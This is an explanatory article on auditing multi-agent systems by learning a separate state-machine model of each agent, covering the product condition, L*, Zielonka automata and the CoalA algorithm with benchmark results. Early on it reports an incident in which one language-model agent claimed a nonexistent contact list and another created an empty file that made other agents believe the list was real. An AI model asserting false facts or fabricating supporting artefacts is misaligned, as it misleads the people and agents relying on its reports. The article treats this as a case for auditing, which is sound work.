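# Recovering models of individual agents from a multi-agent system, and using them in audits

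## Agents, logs and what it means to model each agent separately

A multi-agent system is a set of programs that choose their own actions and affect one another. Recovering agent models means inferring from the system's behaviour a separate description of each program, including what it can do, in what order, and how likely it is to do it. Much of the theory comes from automata learning, a branch of computer science in which researchers infer the inner states of a device by testing it from outside. They have done this for network protocols, bank cards and biometric passports. The same problem now arises for systems built from large language models, whose designers often cannot predict how any one part will behave.

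Suppose an organisation has deployed several such agents, and an auditor can watch the whole system at work or run test cases on it. The auditor usually has to answer questions about single agents, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions, whether the organisation could swap it for a cheaper one without disturbing the rest, and whether it was to blame when something went wrong.

Blame can be hard to assign even with a full record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When o3 asked for the list, another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty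 file with a matching name, and every agent that found the file treated it as evidence that the list was real. The four spent four days searching. o3 made the false claim, but Sonnet's file led the agents to keep believing it. To judge whether a different agent in Sonnet's place would have stopped the search, an auditor needs to know how each agent behaves in situations that the record does not contain.

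Besides a description of each agent, the auditor needs a rule for combining the descriptions to work out what the whole system would do. Reid and colleagues warn that agents which each pass their own evaluation can still fail together, because some failures arise only when agents interact.

### A drafter and a publisher

For example, a system of two agents, a drafter and a publisher, might run a news page. The drafter writes a text, hands it over, and only then writes the next one. The publisher accepts a text, puts it on the page, and only then accepts another. The log records three kinds of action: "draft", "send" and "publish".

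An *agent* is a part of the system that chooses its own actions from what it has seen and remembered. For agents built on language models, Reid and colleagues require a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. They treat every running copy as a separate agent because each has its own context. Two drafters started from the same prompt are therefore two agents, and a log that gives both the same name loses the distinction between them, which the auditor needs.

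The *alphabet* of an agent is the finite set of actions that its model distinguishes. The drafter has the alphabet {draft, send} and the publisher has {send, publish}. "Send" belongs to both, so it is a *shared action*, which happens only when both agents can take part. "Draft" and "publish" are local actions. Treating the handover as a single joint event is a modelling choice. If the drafter left its texts in an inbox and went on writing, the auditor would do better to model the inbox as a third component, with separate actions for a text going in and a text coming out.

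A *trace* is the sequence of recorded actions from one run, for example "draft, send, draft, publish, send". The *projection* of a trace on an agent is what remains after deleting every action outside that agent's alphabet. Here the drafter's projection is "draft, send, draft, send" and the publisher's is "send, publish, send".

An *agent model* is an explicit description of what one agent can do, or how likely it is to do it. The simplest kind is a *state machine*, which has a finite set of states, including a start state, and arrows between them labelled with actions. A trace is possible for the machine if its actions can be followed in order along the arrows from the start state. The drafter's machine has two states, "empty-handed" and "holding a text"; "draft" leads from empty-handed to holding, and "send" leads back. The publisher's machine also has two states, "free" and "busy"; "send"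 leads from free to busy, and "publish" leads back.

Running the two machines together, joined at "send", gives their *composition*. A state of the composition records the current state of every agent. An action can occur when every agent that has it in its alphabet can perform it in its current state. Those agents then move, and the others keep their current states. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement*, by Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, also uses this standard definition. With two states for each agent, there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, and this system can reach all of them.

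| State | Drafter | Publisher | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | empty-handed | free | "draft", leading to state 2 |
| 2 | holding a text | free | "send", leading to state 3 |
| 3 | empty-handed | busy | "draft", leading to state 4; or "publish", leading to state 1 |
| 4 | holding a text | busy | "publish", leading to state 2 |

At the start, the publisher is ready for a "send", but the drafter has nothing to hand over, so the action cannot occur. In state 4, the drafter has a text ready but must wait for the publisher.

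After "draft, send", the system is in state 3, and the next "draft" and the "publish" can come in either order. Either way the system ends up in state 2, passing through state 4 if the drafter is quicker and state 1 if the publisher is. The traces "draft, send, draft, publish" and "draft, send, publish, draft" therefore leave the system in the same state, and they have the same projections ("draft, send, draft" for the drafter and "send, publish" for the publisher). The order of the last two actions reflects only which agent was quicker on that run, so it can't be used to infer what either agent can do.

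The composition cannot produce the trace "draft, send, draft, send". The drafter can produce its projection of this trace, but the publisher's projection is "send, send", which the publisher cannot produce. In general, a composition can produce a trace exactly when each agent can produce its own projection of it. For a real system whose internals the auditor has not seen, this property is a requirement, called the product condition, that may or may not hold.

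Separate models are also much smaller than a model of the whole system. Describing ten two-state agents separately takes twenty states in total, while their composition can have as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Henry and colleagues give this exponential growth as the main reason for learning components separately, because the number of tests needed to learn a system as a whole grows with its number of states.

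### Logs, queries and direct tests

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on the kind of access they have. The weakest kind is a set of recorded logs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build state machines from the logs of language-model agents. They point out that logs contain only positive examples, meaning traces that did occur. Runs in which an agent failed at its task are also positive examples, since they still show something the agent can do. No log entry shows that a trace is impossible. If a thousand recorded runs of the news page never show a second "draft" before the first "publish", the drafter may have to wait for publication, or it may just be slow.

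Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, handovers, state changes and intermediate outputs under an identifier for that particular running copy. A less detailed log may leave the auditor unsure which agent did what, and even a full one omits any hidden channel, a route of influence that nobody thought to record. In their consultations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations seldom connected agents on purpose, outside coding tools. Agents working for different people could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. In those cases nobody has written down the shared actions in advance, so the auditor may have no design document to consult.

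An auditor who can query the whole system can learn things that logs don't contain. For example, the auditor can try "draft, send, draft, send" and see the system refuse the last step. Henry and colleagues study this setting. Their learner is given the full list of actions and can test the system as a whole, but it is not given the number of components or which actions belong to each. A refusal comes from the whole system, so it doesn't identify the component responsible. When "send" fails, either the drafter has no text or the publisher is busy, and the auditor can't tell which from the refusal alone.

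Testing each agent directly removes the ambiguity. The auditor takes the publisher out of the system, plays the part of the drafter, and offers the publisher a second text before it has published the first. Any refusal must then come from the publisher. Direct tests can also reveal abilities that the system never uses, such as the publisher being able to accept a text at the very start. But the test bench is itself a *context* (the other agents and the environment in which an agent is observed), and an agent may act differently in another one. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents together in a sandbox, configured as they will run, as well as one at a time.

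An auditor's access often depends on who owns the agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can in principle provide full logs and allow both system tests and direct tests. When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation normally can't inspect the design, configuration or running state of the others' agents. Each also keeps its logs to itself unless the organisations have built a way to share them.

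### Membership queries, equivalence queries and L*

The theory of learning by tests uses two types of query. A *membership query* asks whether the system can produce a given trace. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed model matches the system, and the answer is either yes or a counterexample, a trace on which model and system differ. Membership queries alone can never establish that a model is correct because, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, any finite set of answers is consistent with infinitely many finite-state behaviours.

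The classic method for combining the two is the L* algorithm, from *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987). The learner keeps a table with a row for each prefix (a way for a run to begin) and a column for each suffix (a way for it to continue). Each cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is possible. The learner treats prefixes with equal rows as one state, because no suffix tried so far distinguishes them. It then checks the table for two defects. If adding one action to a listed prefix produces a row that matches no listed row, the learner has found a new state. If two prefixes have equal rows but the same next action leads to unequal rows, the prefixes represent different states, and the learner adds a column that separates them. Once the table has neither defect, it defines a machine, which the learner submits in an equivalence query. If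 the query returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the table and repeats the checks.

When L* learns the drafter alone, starting with only the empty suffix as a column, it first proposes a machine that can draft any number of times but can never send. The trace "draft, send" is a counterexample. With this trace in the table, the empty trace and "draft" have equal rows, even though "send" is possible after "draft" but not at the start. Adding a column for "send" gives them different rows.

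| Prefix | Possible as it stands? | Possible with "send" added? |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | yes | no |
| draft | yes | yes |
| draft, send | yes | no |
| send | no | no |
| draft, draft | no | no |

The empty trace and "draft, send" now have the same row, which represents the state in which the agent holds no text. The row for "draft" represents the state in which it holds one. Rows with two noes represent traces that cannot happen, and the learner leaves them out of the machine. The remaining prefixes in the full table repeat one of these patterns, so the learner has its two states and the next equivalence query returns yes.

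The number of queries stays manageable. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* bound it for a later variant of the algorithm. If the smallest correct machine has *m* states (including one for impossible traces), the alphabet has *k* actions and no counterexample is longer than *n*, the learner needs at most *m* equivalence queries and about *m*²(1 + *k*) + *m* log *n* membership queries. The equivalence query is the weak point in practice, because nobody can look up whether a model matches a deployed system. Henry and colleagues note that testers instead approximate the answer with a systematic set of trials. A "yes" then means that the trials showed no difference between the model and the system.

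### How a language-model agent differs from a state machine

The drafter and publisher are simpler than real agents. First, a language-model agent is random, so it can act differently in the same situation on different runs. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) therefore models such agents as Markov chains, which are state machines with a probability on every arrow. For example, a drafter might send its text 95% of the time and rewrite it the other 5%. Twenty independent trials of this drafter would have about a 36% chance of never showing a rewrite (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so a "no" to a membership query after a few attempts is only an estimate.

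Memory is a larger difference. The two-state drafter remembers only whether it is holding a text. A language model's next action can depend on anything in its context window, the text it takes in at once, and many agents also keep files and notes. A finite window in theory allows only a finite number of states, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and a window of the same length, there could be 10^500,000 different contexts. Any usable model has to merge these contexts into far fewer states, which does harm if the merged contexts lead to different behaviour. Whether they do may change during a run, because agents can forget important context or drift from their task as an interaction grows long, as Reid and colleagues report.

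The single symbol "draft" covers every text that the drafter might write. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call the distance between raw output and a small set of symbols the vocabulary gap, and someone has to close it before using any of the methods above. Cho and colleagues, for instance, reduce the messages in their twelve datasets to alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols. The choice of symbols limits what an audit can find. If a weather report and a page of customers' home addresses both enter the log as "draft", no one can use a model learned from that log to determine whether the publisher would refuse the addresses.

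## When a system's behaviour can be split into separate agents

The drafter and the publisher form a composition because the example defines them as two machines joined at "send". The auditor of a deployed system instead starts with traces of the whole system and an assignment of actions to agents, which may come from a design document or be a guess. The auditor must then determine whether any set of agent models, run together, would behave like the system. *From global specifications to distributed implementations* (Mukund, 2002) studies the same mathematical problem for designers, who want to turn a description of a whole system into programs for its parts.

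### The product condition

Let L be the set of all traces that the system can produce. For a trace w, let wᵢ be its projection on agent i. The system satisfies the *product condition* if there are sets of traces L₁, …, Lₖ, one for each agent, such that

w is in L exactly when wᵢ is in Lᵢ for every agent i.

Each set Lᵢ is the simplest kind of agent model, a list of everything that agent i can do. The definition does not specify how to choose these sets, and there are infinitely many candidates. A lemma in Mukund's survey, which he credits to P. S. Thiagarajan, leaves only one to test. L satisfies the product condition if and only if it equals the composition of its own projections. The auditor can therefore project all the system's traces onto each agent, use the result as that agent's model, run the models together and compare their combined behaviour with L. If the two differ, no other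 agent models over the same alphabets will reproduce L exactly.

To prove this, first suppose that L equals the composition of its projections. Then the projections are agent models of the required kind. Conversely, suppose that some sets L₁, …, Lₖ satisfy the condition. The composition of the projections can produce every trace in L. To show that it produces nothing else, take any trace w that it can produce. For each agent i, some trace in L, possibly a different one for each agent, has the same projection wᵢ as w. Because that trace is in L, wᵢ is in Lᵢ. This holds for every agent, so w is in L.

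As the proof also shows, the condition means that if an auditor takes the drafter's part from one possible run and the publisher's part from another, and the two parts match on their shared actions, the combined run must also be possible.

Mukund turns the lemma into a decision procedure for an auditor who already has a state machine for the whole system. For each agent, the procedure makes the actions outside that agent's alphabet silent and converts the result into an ordinary state machine. It then compares the composition of these machines with the original. This can be slow. Heljanko and Ştefănescu proved in *Complexity Results for Checking Distributed Implementability* that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This holds even if the original machine is deterministic, meaning that no state has two outgoing arrows with the same label.

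### What separate alphabets assume about order

If "draft" belongs only to the drafter and "publish" only to the publisher, then "draft, publish" and "publish, draft" have the same projections. Any pair of models over these alphabets must therefore allow both orders or neither. An auditor who chooses alphabets so that no agent has both of two actions asserts that their order does not matter whenever they occur next to each other.

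Ştefănescu (2006), in *Automatic Synthesis of Distributed Transition Systems*, states two rules that follow from the product condition. Both apply to *independent* actions, meaning two actions that no single agent has in its alphabet together. Under the swapping rule, exchanging two neighbouring independent actions in a possible trace always gives another possible trace. Under forward closure, if each of two independent actions can come next, then both can occur, one after the other, so an agent cannot remove another agent's option by taking an action that doesn't involve the other agent.

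Forward closure fails easily in practice. Suppose two booking agents compete for the last seat on a flight, and the log contains only "A books" and "B books". Either action can happen first, but the other then cannot. A model that splits the system into two separate agents would predict a double booking. The auditor can correct this by adding a third component for the seat, which has both actions in its alphabet and allows only one of them to occur.

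Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems*, describe the same two rules in terms of decisions. When a system must choose between two actions or put them in order, either at least one agent must have both actions in its alphabet or the decision must make no difference. In the booking system, the seat is the component that can make the decision.

### Refuting a split with a few tests

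An auditor has only a finite list of traces that the system produced or refused, not the whole of L. Henry and colleagues prove a version of the lemma for this situation. An agent's projection counts as seen if at least one produced trace on the list has it. The data are compatible with a given assignment of actions if and only if every refused trace on the list has at least one projection that has not been seen.

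Possible traces always pass this test because each one supplies its own projections, so only an impossible trace can fail it. A counterexample to the assignment consists of one impossible trace and, for every agent, a possible trace with the same projection on that agent. If the list contains no counterexample, the auditor can build models that fit it by allowing each agent to do exactly what it has been observed doing.

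Recorded logs contain no refusals, so every assignment of actions to agents fits them, and logs alone can never show that a split is wrong. An assignment that gives all the actions to one agent also passes every test, because the only trace with the same projection as a refused trace is that trace itself. An auditor wants to know how finely the system can be divided before a counterexample appears. Henry and colleagues show that if an assignment fits the data, it still fits when more actions are grouped together.

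### The news page without "send"

Suppose the news page's log omits "send", perhaps because the drafter passes its texts on through an unmonitored folder. The auditor sees only "draft" and "publish" and assigns one action to each agent.

The publisher still cannot publish a text that the drafter has not written, and at most two texts can be waiting, one with each agent. The number of drafts minus the number of publications therefore stays between 0 and 2 in every visible trace. Neither projection preserves this limit, because over a long enough run the drafter can write any number of texts and the publisher can publish any number. As a result, the composition of the two projections allows "draft" and "publish" in any order and any quantity.

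Three tests are enough to expose the mistake.

| Visible trace | Result | Drafter's projection | Publisher's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | possible | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| draft, publish | possible | draft | publish |
| publish | refused | (nothing) | publish |

The refused trace has the same drafter's projection as the empty trace and the same publisher's projection as "draft, publish". Each agent could therefore do its part, but the system refuses the trace. The trace "draft, draft, draft" is another counterexample, because the drafter also writes three texts in "draft, publish, draft, publish, draft", which the system allows.

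The failure shows that something outside the log links the two agents, but not what it is. Either a handover through a folder or a scheduler that sets when each agent acts would produce these results.

Henry and colleagues also identify which changes to the alphabets would remove a counterexample. They compare the refused trace with the possible traces matched to it, and look for actions that differ in number or order. A new alphabet removes the counterexample only if it contains enough of these actions to distinguish the refused trace from every match. In this example, the new alphabet must contain both "draft" and "publish". These are the only visible actions, so the only repair is to model both agents as one. The resulting machine has three states, for a difference of 0, 1 or 2. It correctly predicts the page's visible behaviour, but an auditor cannot use it to predict what would happen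 with a different publisher. Adding "send" to the log would restore the two separate models.

In a larger system there may be several ways to remove a counterexample, and some of them leave another to be found. Henry and colleagues give an example with four actions, in which the system refuses b as a first action but allows it after a. For one choice of matching traces, putting a and c in the same alphabet removes the counterexample, and so does putting a and b together. But if a is put with c, the auditor can match the refused trace to different possible traces and get a new counterexample. Their learning algorithm, described in the next section, repeats such repairs until the assignment fits the data.

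### Private information at a visible meeting

A split can also fail even when the log is complete and the order of independent actions makes no difference. Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose left or right on their own. They then perform a joint action, "sign", only if their choices match. A's alphabet is {A-left, A-right, sign} and B's is {B-left, B-right, sign}. The choices can come in either order and neither prevents the other, so the system obeys both the swapping rule and forward closure.

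The system cannot produce the trace "A-left, B-right, sign". The trace's projection on A is "A-left, sign", which occurs when both agents choose left. Its projection on B is "B-right, sign", which occurs when both choose right. Both projections come from possible traces, but the trace itself is impossible, so the product condition fails.

In a plain composition, each agent decides whether it can take part in a shared action from its own state alone. A can sign after choosing left and B can sign after choosing right, so the composition allows them to sign together after these choices. The real agents refuse because they compare their choices when they meet, but the log records only the signature and not this comparison.

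Information that agents exchange when they act together can also affect what they do later. In an example by Ştefănescu, one worker can build walls, another can lay floors, and they build roofs together. The system can produce "wall, roof" and "roof, floor", but not "wall, roof, floor". After the roof is built, the second worker can lay a floor only if the first worker did not build a wall beforehand. A model of the second worker that includes only its own actions cannot represent this dependence.

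Zielonka's *asynchronous automata*, a 1987 model of distributed systems, allow such exchanges. Each agent still has its own states, but each shared action has a joint table that lists the combinations of the participants' states in which the action can occur, and the states the participants move to afterwards. The table for "sign" contains left with left and right with right, but not the mixed pairs. Agents that do not take part in an action do not affect it and keep their states. Plain composition is the special case in which the table contains every combination of states in which each participant can act.

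*Synthesising Asynchronous Automata from Fair Specifications* (2025) states Zielonka's theorem for any finite, deterministic state machine with the diamond property, which means that two independent actions can be swapped without changing the resulting state. For every such machine, there is a finite asynchronous automaton with the same traces, whose agents exchange information when they meet. Mukund notes that the original theorem lets an observer inspect the final states of all the agents and reject a run after it has happened. A run of a real system can't be rejected afterwards, so the theorem then also requires forward closure. Under this condition, a finite-state system can be divided into agents that exchange information when they meet if and only if it obeys both ordering rules.

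The resulting agents can be very large. If the smallest machine for the whole system has n states and the system has k agents, Mukund gives a bound of 2^O(2ᵏ · n log n) on the number of states of each agent, so adding one agent doubles the exponent. *From Trees to Tree-Like* (2026) still describes Zielonka's result as computationally intensive. The agents are also less useful to an auditor than those of a plain composition, because what an agent does at a shared action can depend on the states of the other agents taking part. An auditor who replaces B can therefore reuse A's model unchanged only if they know how A and the new B would coordinate their choices at shared actions.

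Checking whether such a division exists is much easier than constructing it. Heljanko and Ştefănescu show that the check takes only polynomial time for a deterministic machine. An auditor who has a machine for the whole system can use the check to diagnose why a division fails. If the system breaks an ordering rule, some link between the agents is missing from the alphabets. If it obeys both rules but fails the product condition, the agents are exchanging information at actions that the log records.

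In the second case, a more detailed log can restore the split. If the log records "sign-left" and "sign-right" as separate actions, A can perform "sign-left" only after "A-left", and B only after "B-left". After a mixed pair of choices, A and B have no signing action in common, so plain composition gives the right result. The same method works for every asynchronous automaton. If the label of each shared action included the states of all the participants before and after it, every agent could check its own entry without consulting the others. For agents built on language models, the label would also have to include the relevant features of any text handed over, because "send" alone omits them.

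### Dividing a task among agents

Karimadini and Lin approach the problem as designers of robot teams and similar systems. They start from a deterministic state machine for a whole task, give each agent its projection of the task, and ask when the agents will together carry out the original. They give four conditions, two of which are the ordering rules. Another rules out failures like the one in the signing example by requiring that combining parts of different runs that begin with the same shared action never produces a trace outside the task.

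The remaining condition is needed because Karimadini and Lin require the team and the task to be *bisimilar*, which means they must offer the same choices at every point as well as produce the same traces. A task can meet the product condition and still fail this requirement. Suppose a supervisor may privately "approve" a payment before the supervisor and a clerk jointly "open" the file, and they can jointly "pay" only if the supervisor has approved. The clerk's projection has two arrows labelled "open", one to a state where "pay" is possible and one to a dead end. If the clerk's machine takes the arrow to the dead end after an approval, the payment cannot go ahead, although the task allows it. The composition can still produce exactly the right traces, but it gets stuck on some runs. Merging the clerk's two states solves the problem in this example, because the supervisor's machine already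 blocks payments without approval.

When a task meets all four conditions, the agents complete it if each carries out its own part. A task that breaks the ordering rules is harder to fix. The designer might look for a smaller version that obeys the swapping rule and still uses every action, but *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012) cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a version exists.

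A successful division may also stop working when an agent loses access to a shared action. Karimadini and Lin call the loss *passive* if the action can continue without that agent. This requires that the agent was receiving the action from another agent, and that every agent it was passing the action to has another source. If the agent was the action's only source, the action stops for the whole team.

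Even a passive loss can let the agents perform a task incorrectly. In one example, the task is to perform a and then b. One agent performs a, another performs b, and a coordinator with both actions in its alphabet keeps them in order. If the coordinator no longer receives a, the other two agents can still perform their actions, but nothing prevents b from coming first. The task remains divisible after passive losses only if the four conditions still hold for the reduced alphabets. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after any change to which agents receive which messages, even if no agent's own program has changed.

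### Rare traces

The product condition concerns only which traces are possible, not how often they occur. Suppose that A and B sometimes sign after choosing differently, but only in 1% of attempts. The trace "A-left, B-right, sign" is now possible, which removes the counterexample, so the system satisfies the product condition. Each agent's signing still depends heavily on the other's choice, and an auditor can discover this only by studying how often each trace occurs.

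Rare traces can also lead an auditor to reject the split wrongly. An auditor who sets up a mismatch and sees no signature in a few attempts may record a refusal, but would need about 300 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one signature.

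## Learning agent models by querying the whole system

An auditor who can test a system but has no state machine for it could learn one with L* and then divide it using Mukund's procedure, but learning a large system this way takes too many tests. CoalA, a program by Henry and colleagues, avoids that step by learning a small model for each agent while working out which actions belong to which agent.

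CoalA has three parts. Several copies of L*, called learners, run side by side, one for each presumed agent. An adapter turns their queries about single agents into tests of the whole system. An orchestrator sets how many presumed agents there are and which actions each one has. To make the adapter easier to follow, suppose at first that the auditor knows the agents' alphabets: {draft, send} for the drafter and {send, publish} for the publisher.

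### Turning a question about one agent into a system test

L* needs answers to membership queries about the drafter alone, such as whether it can do "draft, send, draft". The adapter can test a trace of purely local actions directly on the system. But "draft, send, draft" contains "send", which also needs the publisher, so the adapter must combine it with a matching publisher trace. It keeps a list of confirmed traces for each agent, which it gets by projecting traces the system has produced onto that agent. It looks for a confirmed publisher trace with the same shared actions in the same order, interleaves the two traces, and tests the result on the system.

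Suppose the system has already produced "draft, send, publish". The publisher's confirmed traces then include "send, publish", which has one "send", like the query "draft, send, draft". The adapter can therefore test "draft, send, publish, draft" on the system. The system produces this sequence, so the drafter can do "draft, send, draft".

A refusal is just as informative when the adapter builds the test this way. If the query is whether the publisher can do "send, publish, publish", the adapter takes "draft, send" from the drafter's list and tests "draft, send, publish, publish", which the system refuses. The drafter is known to be able to do "draft, send", so under the product condition the publisher must be unable to do "send, publish, publish". Henry and colleagues prove that every yes or no obtained this way is correct for the agent concerned, provided that the alphabets are right.

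### Unknown answers

Sometimes the adapter has no confirmed trace that fits a query. To check whether the drafter can do "draft, send, draft, send", it needs a confirmed trace of the publisher with two sends. If there is none, it returns "unknown". The publisher's learner may be stuck at the same moment on "send, publish, send", which needs a confirmed trace of the drafter with two sends. Membership queries cannot resolve this, because each agent's list lacks the trace that the other's query needs. An equivalence query can, if it returns a trace such as "draft, send, publish, draft, send", which confirms both sequences.

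Until then, the learners work with gaps in their tables. Henry and colleagues use a 2006 extension of L* by Grinchtein and others that allows a cell to hold a question mark. Two rows are compatible unless one has a yes where the other has a no. Compatible rows may still represent different states. For example, the row "yes, ?" is compatible with both "yes, yes" and "yes, no", which are incompatible with each other.

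As a result, several smallest machines may fit the same table, and the learner has to find one. This search is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. CoalA first checks whether an earlier machine still fits, then tries a fast heuristic. If both fail, it uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of constraints. The solver is the slowest part of the method.

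### Refusals charged to the wrong agent

When every learner has a model ready, the adapter composes them and submits a single equivalence query. If the counterexample is a possible trace that the composition cannot produce, all its projections go onto the confirmed lists, and at least one learner must extend its model. A refused trace that the composition can produce is harder to use, because it shows that some agent's model allows too much but not which agent's.

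To narrow down which agent's model caused a mismatch, Henry and colleagues assume that the equivalence query always returns a shortest counterexample. The model and the system then agree on everything before the last action, so the error can only be in the model of an agent with that action in its alphabet. If the last action is "publish", that agent must be the publisher, but if it is "send", it could be either agent.

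This happens on the news page at the first step. Neither learner can establish whether its agent can begin with "send", because a query about one agent needs a confirmed "send" from the other, and neither has one. Suppose both learners assume the answer is yes. The composition then allows "send" at the start, the system refuses it, and the adapter passes the refusal to both learners. The refusal is correct for the drafter, which had no text, but wrong for the publisher, which was free and could have accepted a "send". Henry and colleagues call such a result a spurious counterexample. The publisher's learner now has a false entry, and its next models will show a publisher that never accepts anything.

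To make this reversible, each learner saves a copy of its table before entering a refusal that came from an equivalence query. When the equivalence query later returns "draft, send" as a possible trace, its projection on the publisher, "send", contradicts the false entry, so the learner restores the saved copy and enters "send" as possible. Backtracking discards everything the learner added to its table after the mistake, but the adapter keeps its confirmed traces. Overwriting only the false entry would take less work, but Henry and colleagues rejected that option because a learner that keeps receiving spurious counterexamples might then never finish.

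Every counterexample gives at least one learner correct information about its agent. When the system refuses a trace, at least one suspect cannot do its part, because if all of them could, the product condition would make the whole trace possible.

### Finding the alphabets

In an audit, the alphabets may be unknown. The orchestrator initially treats all actions as unconnected and gives each one its own alphabet and learner. Whenever an equivalence query returns a counterexample, the orchestrator applies the test from the previous section to all the traces collected. If every refused trace still has a projection that no possible trace shares, the orchestrator keeps the current alphabets and passes the counterexample to the adapter. Otherwise, it adds an alphabet that removes the conflict, drops any alphabet contained in another, and starts new learners.

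On the news page, the three initial learners test only repetitions of their own action. The system allows "draft" and refuses "send" and "publish", so the first composition allows any number of drafts and no other action. Two traces of length two contradict this composition, because the system refuses "draft, draft" and allows "draft, send". If the equivalence query returns "draft, draft", the assignment stays the same, because no possible trace on record contains two drafts, and the learner for "draft" limits its model to one draft.

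The trace "draft, send" conflicts with the assignment. The system performed "send" after "draft" but refused it as a first action, and a model whose alphabet is {send} cannot represent the difference. The refused trace is identical to the empty trace if we look only at "draft" and "publish", and identical to "draft, send" if we look only at "send". Only an alphabet with both "draft" and "send" distinguishes the refused trace from the other two.

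The orchestrator now has the alphabets {draft, send} and {publish}. The shortest possible trace with a publication is "draft, send, publish". It causes the next conflict because the system refused "publish" at the start. The refused trace differs from the empty trace in "publish", and from "draft, send, publish" in "draft" and "send". The new alphabet must therefore contain "publish" and either "draft" or "send".

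| Alphabets | New possible trace | Refused trace it conflicts with | Smallest alphabets that remove the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| {draft}, {send}, {publish} | draft, send | send | {draft, send} |
| {draft, send}, {publish} | draft, send, publish | publish | {send, publish} or {draft, publish} |

If the orchestrator adds {send, publish}, it has the true alphabets, and the learners can finish their work as described above.

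If it adds {draft, publish}, another conflict follows. The system refuses "draft, publish", but projecting "draft, send, publish" on {draft, publish} gives that same trace, and "draft" alone is possible for the other component. The only repair of the smallest size is to add {send, publish} after all, which results in three components. The {draft, publish} component is unnecessary. It is the three-state machine from the previous section, which keeps the number of drafts minus the number of publications between 0 and 2. The drafter and publisher already enforce this limit between them, so the composition still predicts the system correctly. But an auditor who took the components for agents would report three agents instead of two, and a direct link between drafting and publishing that does not exist.

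Henry and colleagues describe the same kind of choice in a four-action example. Their program takes either option when both are equally small, and they leave the search for the best overall assignment to future work. After a run, an auditor can at least test whether a component is redundant by removing it and checking whether the composition of the rest has the same traces.

### What the theorem guarantees

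Henry and colleagues prove that CoalA terminates and that the composition of the models it returns has the same traces as the system. The proof assumes that the system behaves like a finite, deterministic state machine, that both kinds of query receive exact answers, and that the counterexamples are as short as possible.

The orchestrator can change the alphabets only finitely many times, because each change puts together actions that no single alphabet contained before, and the process must stop once one alphabet contains every action. CoalA then learns the system as a single component, so its answer for a system that cannot be divided is correct but unhelpful.

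Between two changes, the learners must settle on their models. If a learner has wrongly excluded a trace, every possible system trace with that projection is a counterexample to the composition. The equivalence query returns the shortest counterexample, so only shorter traces can come before the one that corrects the mistake. Henry and colleagues show that these traces, which are finite in number, can delay the correction only finitely often. If the query could return counterexamples of arbitrary length, the mistake might never be corrected.

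The theorem covers the composition but not the number of components. A returned model need not match the agent it represents, as a later section explains.

### How much testing CoalA saves

Henry and colleagues compared CoalA with L* applied to the whole system, and with Coal, their earlier program, which receives the correct alphabets at the start. They limited each run to 30 minutes. They counted queries because, in practice, running the tests takes far longer than the learner's calculations.

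Their first benchmark consisted of 300 randomly generated systems with 4 to 9 components. Each component had 5 to 9 states and two local actions, and the components shared further actions according to one of five patterns. In one pattern, all the components shared the same two actions. In another, the components formed two groups, and every member of one group shared actions with every member of the other. Twelve systems had more than 100,000 states, and the largest had 379,034.

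CoalA needed five to six orders of magnitude fewer membership queries than L* on many of the highly concurrent systems, according to the results section (the abstract has "up to five"). It typically needed slightly more equivalence queries on the smaller systems, but it scaled better, and tenfold savings were not uncommon. Some runs did not finish in time because of the SAT solver's search for models that fit incomplete tables, not because of the number of queries.

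CoalA performed much worse on 328 systems derived from Petri nets, a notation in which tokens moving between places represent the progress of a process. It found between two and nine components in a typical net but needed more equivalence queries than L*. Henry and colleagues explain that these nets are mostly sequential. One part finishes, a single shared action follows, and then the next part starts. In such a system, the components' numbers of states add up instead of multiplying, so learning the components separately saves little. The same would apply to a chain of language-model agents in which each agent works once and passes its result on.

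The remaining benchmark used two models that can be made larger by changing their parameters. One represents the management of cloud operations and the other a group of producers and consumers. The table gives the smallest and largest versions of each.

| System | States | Membership queries: CoalA | Coal | L* | Equivalence queries: CoalA / Coal / L* | Components: found by CoalA / given to Coal |
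|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operations, smallest | 690 | 7,686 | 880 | 2,740,128 | 106 / 24 / 88 | 9 / 5 |
| Cloud operations, largest | 10,824 | 33,616 | 9,532 | 91,178,900 | 111 / 30 / 227 | 10 / 6 |
| Producers and consumers, smallest | 170 | 451 | 118 | 160,126 | 22 / 11 / 30 | 3 / 3 |
| Producers and consumers, largest | 30,344 | 2,454 | 1,269 | 222,567,729 | 34 / 17 / 193 | 7 / 7 |

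If each membership query took one second, L* would need about seven years to learn the largest producer-consumer system, and CoalA would need 41 minutes. Neither figure includes the equivalence queries, each of which would require a separate test campaign. On the largest cloud model, CoalA took 709 seconds of computing time and L* only 143, but in this experiment a simulated system answered every query almost instantly.

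The cloud models also show that the choice of alphabets matters outside toy examples. CoalA found nine or ten components where the correct assignment has five or six. Knowing the alphabets in advance cut the number of membership queries by a further factor of 3.5 on the largest version and almost 9 on the smallest. An auditor with even partial documentation of which agent can perform which action should therefore use it.

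The comparison probably overstates CoalA's advantage over the best whole-system methods. L* dates from 1987, and Henry and colleagues list newer algorithms, such as TTT, as more efficient. They propose using these algorithms inside CoalA, which would reduce its queries too, but they did not run them on the whole systems as a baseline.

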